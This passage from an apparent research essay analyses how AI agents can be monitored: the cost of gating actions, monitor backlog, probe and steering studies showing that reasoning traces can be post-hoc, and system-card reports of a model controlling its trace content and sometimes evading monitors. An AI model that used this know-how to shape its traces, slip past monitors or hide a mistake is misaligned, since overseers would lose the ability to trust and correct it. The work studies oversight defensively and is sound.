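The arithmetic in the rest of this section is illustrative. It combines measurements from different experiments and assumes that every turn and every check takes the same time. If an agent needs s seconds per action, a check takes m seconds, and a gate applies to a fraction f of the actions, then

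slowdown = 1 + f × m / s.

If a turn takes 5.8 seconds and a check takes 33 seconds, gating every action makes each one take 38.8 seconds, or 6.7 times as long. Gating one action in twenty adds an average of 1.65 seconds per action, making the average action take 1.3 times as long.

| Time per action without a gate | Every action gated | One in twenty gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53 s | 22.6 times | 2.1 times |
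| 5.8 s | 6.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 8.8 s | 4.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 30 s | 2.1 times | 1.06 times |

The fastest agents slow down the most proportionally. The slowdown would be smaller for agents that use slow tools, because the turn times of 5.8, 8.8 and 30 seconds include only the model's own work.

Even human review adds little delay on average if it is rare. A 30-minute review of one action in a thousand adds an average of 1.8 seconds per action, about as much as the 33-second check on one in twenty. But a user whose action is reviewed still waits half an hour.

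A gate protects only the actions it covers, so gating a random one in twenty actions would miss most dangerous deletions. The developers would have to pick out the actions that are hard to undo, ideally with fixed rules that run in milliseconds.

The wait also depends on what the gate guarantees. If the monitor must have read the basis of a1, one 33-second check is enough, because that basis is fixed once the model has generated the action. If the monitor must have read everything in the log at the moment of release, and the agent keeps reasoning and adds an entry every 5.8 seconds, five more entries arrive during the check. Unless later checks take less than 5.8 seconds, entries keep arriving and a1 never runs, so this gate needs a pause in the reasoning or a cut-off.

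Gating can also disrupt other monitors. Modgil tested one that adds signs of trouble to a running total, which fades with a half-life of 150 seconds. In replays of 20 recorded runs, the total reached the alarm level in 19 runs when actions were 5 seconds apart, in 5 when they were 30 seconds apart, and in 1 when they were 60 seconds apart. A gate that stretched the interval from 5.8 to 38.8 seconds could therefore keep this monitor from raising an alarm even though the agent's behavior had not changed. A monitor that counted per action instead of per second gave the same results at every speed. Staleness limits involve the same choice between seconds and entries, because the number of entries in ten seconds changes with the agent's speed.

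### An overseer who falls behind

Without a gate, the agent runs at full speed and the overseer reads when it can. That works only if the overseer keeps up. Take one monitor that judges one action at a time, in order. It starts on the first action at 5.8 seconds and finishes the nth at 5.8 + 33n seconds, whereas the agent takes its nth action at 5.8n seconds. The verdict on action n therefore comes

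33n − 5.8(n − 1) seconds

after the action.

| Actions taken | Actions judged by then | Delay before the verdict on the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 minutes |
| 100 | 17 | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 | 175 | 7.6 hours |

After 100 actions, the agent has been working for less than ten minutes, but the monitor won't reach a verdict on the latest action for another 45. No consistency model shortens this delay. Even if the log were linearizable and every entry reached the monitor instantly, the monitor would still be reading about actions the agent took much earlier. Even the agent with 30-second turns gets three seconds further ahead of the monitor with every action, so the delay reaches 5.5 minutes after 100 actions.

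Processing several checks together, or batching, stops the delay from growing. Fayyazi and colleagues found that with 24 calls in a batch, each used only 3.2 seconds of a graphics processor's time. At that rate, one processor can check actions faster than the agent takes them.

At 3.2 seconds per action, a monitor takes about 77 seconds to review a batch of 24. If it waits for 24 actions from the same agent before it starts, the oldest has already waited 133 seconds, so the verdict on it comes after about three and a half minutes, far too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Batching suits an overseer who wants to review everything the agent has done, but it makes a gate slower.

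Running several monitors in parallel works better for one agent. Each verdict comes 33 seconds after the action it judges, and the agent acts every 5.8 seconds, so six monitors taking turns could keep up (33 / 5.8 is about 5.7). The developers would pay for six times the hardware, and the agent would still take five more actions before receiving an objection.

Another option is to let the agent run ahead by at most k unread actions and pause it when it reaches the limit. This is bounded staleness counted in versions, except that an action counts as read only once the monitor has judged it, not when it is delivered. With k = 10 and a single monitor, the agent reaches the limit after 11 actions, in about a minute. After that, it can take a new action only when the monitor finishes judging an earlier one, which happens every 33 seconds. A hundred actions take about 50 minutes, compared with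 10 minutes without a limit and 65 with a gate on every action. A larger k delays the first pause but doesn't change the speed afterwards.

The allowance is useful when the agent works in bursts. Suppose it takes ten actions in 58 seconds and then runs a test suite for five minutes. The monitor finishes all ten verdicts about 20 seconds before the tests end, so the agent never has to pause. Over a long run, though, the agent must on average take at least as long per action as the monitor does, or the backlog will eventually fill any allowance.

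An allowance of ten unread actions also permits ten unread deletions. It limits the damage possible before the overseer reacts but doesn't prevent any single action, so irreversible actions still need a gate.

### How much of the speed gain is left

Developers let agents reason and act simultaneously to save time, so a guarantee that adds as much waiting as this saves defeats the purpose. ETA, which starts tool calls before the model has finished reasoning, ran 1.33 times as fast as the strongest earlier system. On a 5.8-second turn, that speedup would save about 1.44 seconds per action. The table compares this saving with the wait each guarantee adds.

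| Guarantee | Average wait added per action | Share of the saving given back |
|---|---|---|
| Causally consistent screen, no gate | None for the agent | None |
| Every action intercepted and logged before it runs | 8 ms | 0.6% |
| Regular sequential read before each action | 145 ms | 10% |
| Linearizable read before each action | 234 ms | 16% |
| Monitor's verdict before one action in twenty | 1.65 s | 115% |
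| Monitor's verdict before every action | 33 s | About 23 times the saving |

The times for the two database reads are 99th-percentile figures across continents, so a typical read would be faster, and a log in the same building would be faster still. An agent can therefore have accurate records and up-to-date reads and keep nearly all its speed. With the 33-second monitor, gating more than about one action in 23 cancels the time saved.

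A limit on unread actions also cancels the saving, because once the agent reaches the limit, it acts every 33 seconds whether its own turns take 5.8 seconds or 4.4. If monitors run in parallel, the faster agent keeps its speed but needs eight of them instead of six.

Checks add proportionally less delay when an agent thinks for minutes before each action than when it takes many quick actions. With Qwen3-32B, AsyncReasoning cut the wait on hard maths problems from 32 minutes to 8. A single 33-second check would add back about 2% of the time saved.

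The wait also gives the agent time to object to its own command, if it keeps reasoning. In the snapshot example, the agent writes r3 one second after issuing a1. Holding the deletion for 33 seconds would leave ample time for an objection, and even a two-second hold would be long enough for r3 to reach the log. Something would still have to read r3 and stop the deletion.

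## What a consistent record cannot show about the cause of an action

Holding an action until someone has read the reasoning is worthwhile only if the reasoning influenced the choice of action. Suppose a perfect context log of the snapshot deletion shows that the model's context contained only the operator's instruction, the list of snapshots, r1 ("snapshot S is old") and r2 ("delete S") when it generated a1. The overseer then knows B(a1) exactly. But the log would be the same if the model had chosen to delete S as soon as it read the list, and then written r1 and r2 to fit that choice.

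### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Some researchers have looked for the difference inside the model. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict something, such as whether the model will call a tool. The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

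Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the models had to choose between calling a tool and doing something else, such as asking for missing information. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

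A probe can predict a decision without having found its cause, so the researchers also tried steering. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning over cases with a tool call (μ₊) and over cases without one (μ₋). They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations h while the model ran:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The paper's abstract gives the share of decisions that flipped as 7% to 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, it ranged from 11% to 79%:

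| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction flipped no decisions at all.

The steered models often wrote reasons that matched their actions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it argued that the user probably wanted the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. A consistent record of that run would contain a complete, readable argument for the call and no sign of the steering that produced it.

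This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before it reasoned, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and chose its action. Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned than when it answered directly (62% versus 29% for induced calls on When2Call), so part of the effect may have come through the written reasoning.

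Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of yes-or-no questions. These models follow instructions but haven't had the training that reasoning models get. The table compares how well a probe predicted the answer before any reasoning with how much the reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B.

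| Task | Probe score, range over five models | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging claims about sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped this model most. One would expect this if the model works out the answer as it writes.

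Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering equally strongly in random directions. Some steered models invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

An answer that forms early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though the models barely needed reasoning for that task. So even if the snapshot agent had decided to delete S before it wrote r1, an entry like r3 might still have stopped it if it was in the context in time.

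### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Their probe of one model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.664 before the model reasoned, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. On that version, the probe scored 0.997 straight after the prompt, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

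The score of 0.976 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model has written its argument and the probe may be picking up that text. Mendi and Bent therefore altered the reasoning to see whether the decision changed. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect evidently came from disturbing the usual format. Decisions based on the first half of the real reasoning were closer to the original ones than decisions based on filler, so the content had a modest influence.

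Asking for reasoning also changed how the untrained model behaved. It spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without reasoning, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. A developer who switches reasoning on to make an agent easier to audit may therefore change the behavior being audited.

### Do these results conflict?

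Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family, so the difference between their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models, although nobody has run both tests on both models. It is often obvious from the prompt whether a request matches an available tool, but less obvious whether a conversation needs an interruption. Esakkiraja and colleagues also don't compare their main results with those of a classifier that reads only the prompt, so some of their probes' success may reflect how easy the requests were to tell apart.

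Findings on reasoning models disagree more sharply. Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B, and found that steering had a negligible effect, even on anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. They suggest that training on long reasoning makes a model's answer depend more on what it has written. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two reasoning models, but they left GPT-OSS 20B out of that test because its design calls for a different steering technique. The studies used different models, tasks and methods, so the available results can't show which of these differences matters.

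All three studies looked at single decisions. In a long agent run, the activations just before r2 already reflect r1 and every earlier step. A probe that predicts the deletion from those activations may be detecting a decision that r1 produced, so its success doesn't show that the agent decided without reasoning.

ETA gives a rough idea of how early real agents settle on a call. In its customer-service tests, the program started some calls before the model had finished reasoning, and the model went on to make about 69% of them. The share for all calls would probably be lower, because ETA only starts a call when it is already fairly confident.

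### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An overseer without access to activations can still look for contradictions in the text. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked whether each stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the agent's action matched that decision.

The agents nearly always did what they said they would. When they put their decision in an explicit tag, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (counting only the 62% of DeepSeek's answers with a readable tag). When a program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the contradiction rate appeared to be 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. These rates were inflated because a player who weighs several moves mentions all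 of them, and the program often picked the wrong one. A monitor that extracts the plan from r2 this way would report many false contradictions.

The gap came earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. Wang had Haiku write down its chance of winning, the price of staying in the game as a share of the pot, the rule it was following, and its decision. In one hand, the chance was 0.42 and the price was 0.167. The rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05. Haiku restated this rule correctly but called instead of raising, citing its hand's "marginal strength".

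Wang could trace the cause of 653 decisions in which Haiku differed from a reference strategy. Haiku had misjudged its chances in 37.8% of them and misapplied its own rule in 33.4%, and the remaining 28.8% were close calls. In 99.5% of the misapplications, Haiku was more cautious than its rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in only 8.4% of its errors, so the pattern depends on the model.

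Overseers can use this kind of check without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. If the snapshot agent had written "only delete snapshots that have a second copy", then "S has no second copy", then "delete S", a monitor could flag the deletion from the text alone.

Agreement between the stated conclusion and the action doesn't show that the reasoning affected the action. A model that had decided to call before it wrote any reasoning could still argue for a call, state "call" and then call, which would pass Wang's test. The low mismatch rates are therefore compatible with early decisions of the kind Esakkiraja and colleagues found.

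### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour they care about. Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers removed a direction in the model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was connected to what determined its verdict. Yet a jury of three language models couldn't grade the analyses reliably, even with the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. It gave the right grade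 in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

The other study gave models hints that appeared to come from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hints had changed, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Despite the monitor's success, it remained unclear whether the traces were faithful.

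Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should label each step in the argument for it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the deletion of S, a context log supports the claim that r2 was available to the model. The claim that r2 determined a1 is an assumption until somebody tests it. Finding out whether a monitor that reads traces like this one catches bad deletions requires a separate test on deletions whose outcome is known.

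A trace can be useful without being a full account because a monitor often needs only one revealing sentence. If an agent writes that it will delete S to hide a mistake, an overseer should stop it, even if other factors also contributed to that decision. However, a sealed record can show that the agent never mentioned hiding a mistake before a1, but it can't show that the wish to hide one played no part.

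Task difficulty also matters. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from gdmalignment, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers argue that traces are often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need them, but should be informative on tasks too hard to complete without written reasoning. The results on logical deduction fit this argument. It gives an overseer less reassurance about the snapshot, because a model doesn't need long reasoning to issue a delete command. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

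### What developers disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that read only the reasoning trace, only the actions, or both. Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter traces and more of them are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows when Astra's traces are longer.

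In two of the tests, one of them about destructive actions, the gap remained even for longer traces. The testers' changes to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of those changes. A perfect record would preserve those reasons and place them correctly before the action, but it would still mislead the overseer.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI also reports that:

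- Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.
- Astra has much more control over what its traces contain. When users gave instructions about the trace itself, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of such traces, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Asked to think about something unrelated to a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.
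- When testers instructed it to, Astra could sometimes evade monitors.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning. In its tests, OpenAI also found that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions, and it gives this as the reason for releasing the model anyway.

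The cause of the decline is unclear. News reports suggested that Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs the same layers several times for each token and so allows more computation between written words. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this, and says it is quite confident that no change in architecture explains the increase in control. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the idea on small open models. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters was told to conceal a hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Loops may therefore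 contribute to the decline, but the tested models are too small to show what happened with Astra.

Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon is milder. As Davies and Bearman quote it, Google DeepMind's safety report calls monitoring "more challenging compared to past models" but describes the traces as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google found that Argon had no more control over the content of its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro did over traces of the same length.

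Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for disclosures on five points:

| What developers should disclose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw traces, and details of the architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How readable the traces are | Partial | Partial | Partial |
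| Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How often monitors miss harmful behaviour | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much the trace helps a monitor, compared with actions alone | Full | Full | Full |

The only point that all three companies cover fully concerns monitorability. None publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, which Davies and Bearman say should cover reasons invented afterwards, text that helps the computation without describing it, and hidden codes. The companies also use different tests and mostly run them privately, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. An overseer can learn from these disclosures that reading a particular agent's traces probably helps, but not how often those traces leave out what determined an action.

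### Testing against the right text

Tests of faithfulness need a consistent record. The usual test removes or alters the reasoning, runs the model again and counts how often the action changes. If a tester trusts the overseer's screen and removes r3, a1 won't change, because r3 was never in the context that produced a1. The tester would conclude that the agent ignores its own reasoning.

Such errors distort the results of a whole study. Suppose that removing the real basis changes a share d of actions, and that a share w of the actions in the sample are shown with text from outside their basis. If nothing else varies between runs, the tester will measure

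(1 − w) × d.

With invented figures of d = 60% and w = 30%, the result is 42%, and the reasoning looks less influential than it is.

Tests of monitorability err in the opposite direction. If the text beside a1 includes r4, "S is gone", any monitor can tell that the agent deleted S. The monitor will score well on the test but give no warning in real use, because r4 isn't written until after the deletion.

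Monitors in OpenAI's tests have already had trouble with missing text and the order of events. One test checked whether a model got the user's confirmation before acting. Some of the errors with Astra arose because the model relied on an approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a monitor failed to track details such as whether the approval came before the code ran. A log that records the order of all approvals and actions would show whether approval came first, without anyone having to interpret the trace.

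With an action stamp and a log of the context, a tester can rebuild exactly what the model had when it generated a1. The tester can then run the model many times with r2 and many times without it, and compare how often it deletes S:

effect of r2 = P(delete S | list, r1, r2) − P(delete S | list, r1).

Following Mendi and Bent, the tester should also replace r2 with neutral filler of the same length, since an unusual format can change a decision by itself. If the model deletes S about equally often in all three conditions, r2 probably made little difference, and the tester should look for the cause in r1 or the list of snapshots.
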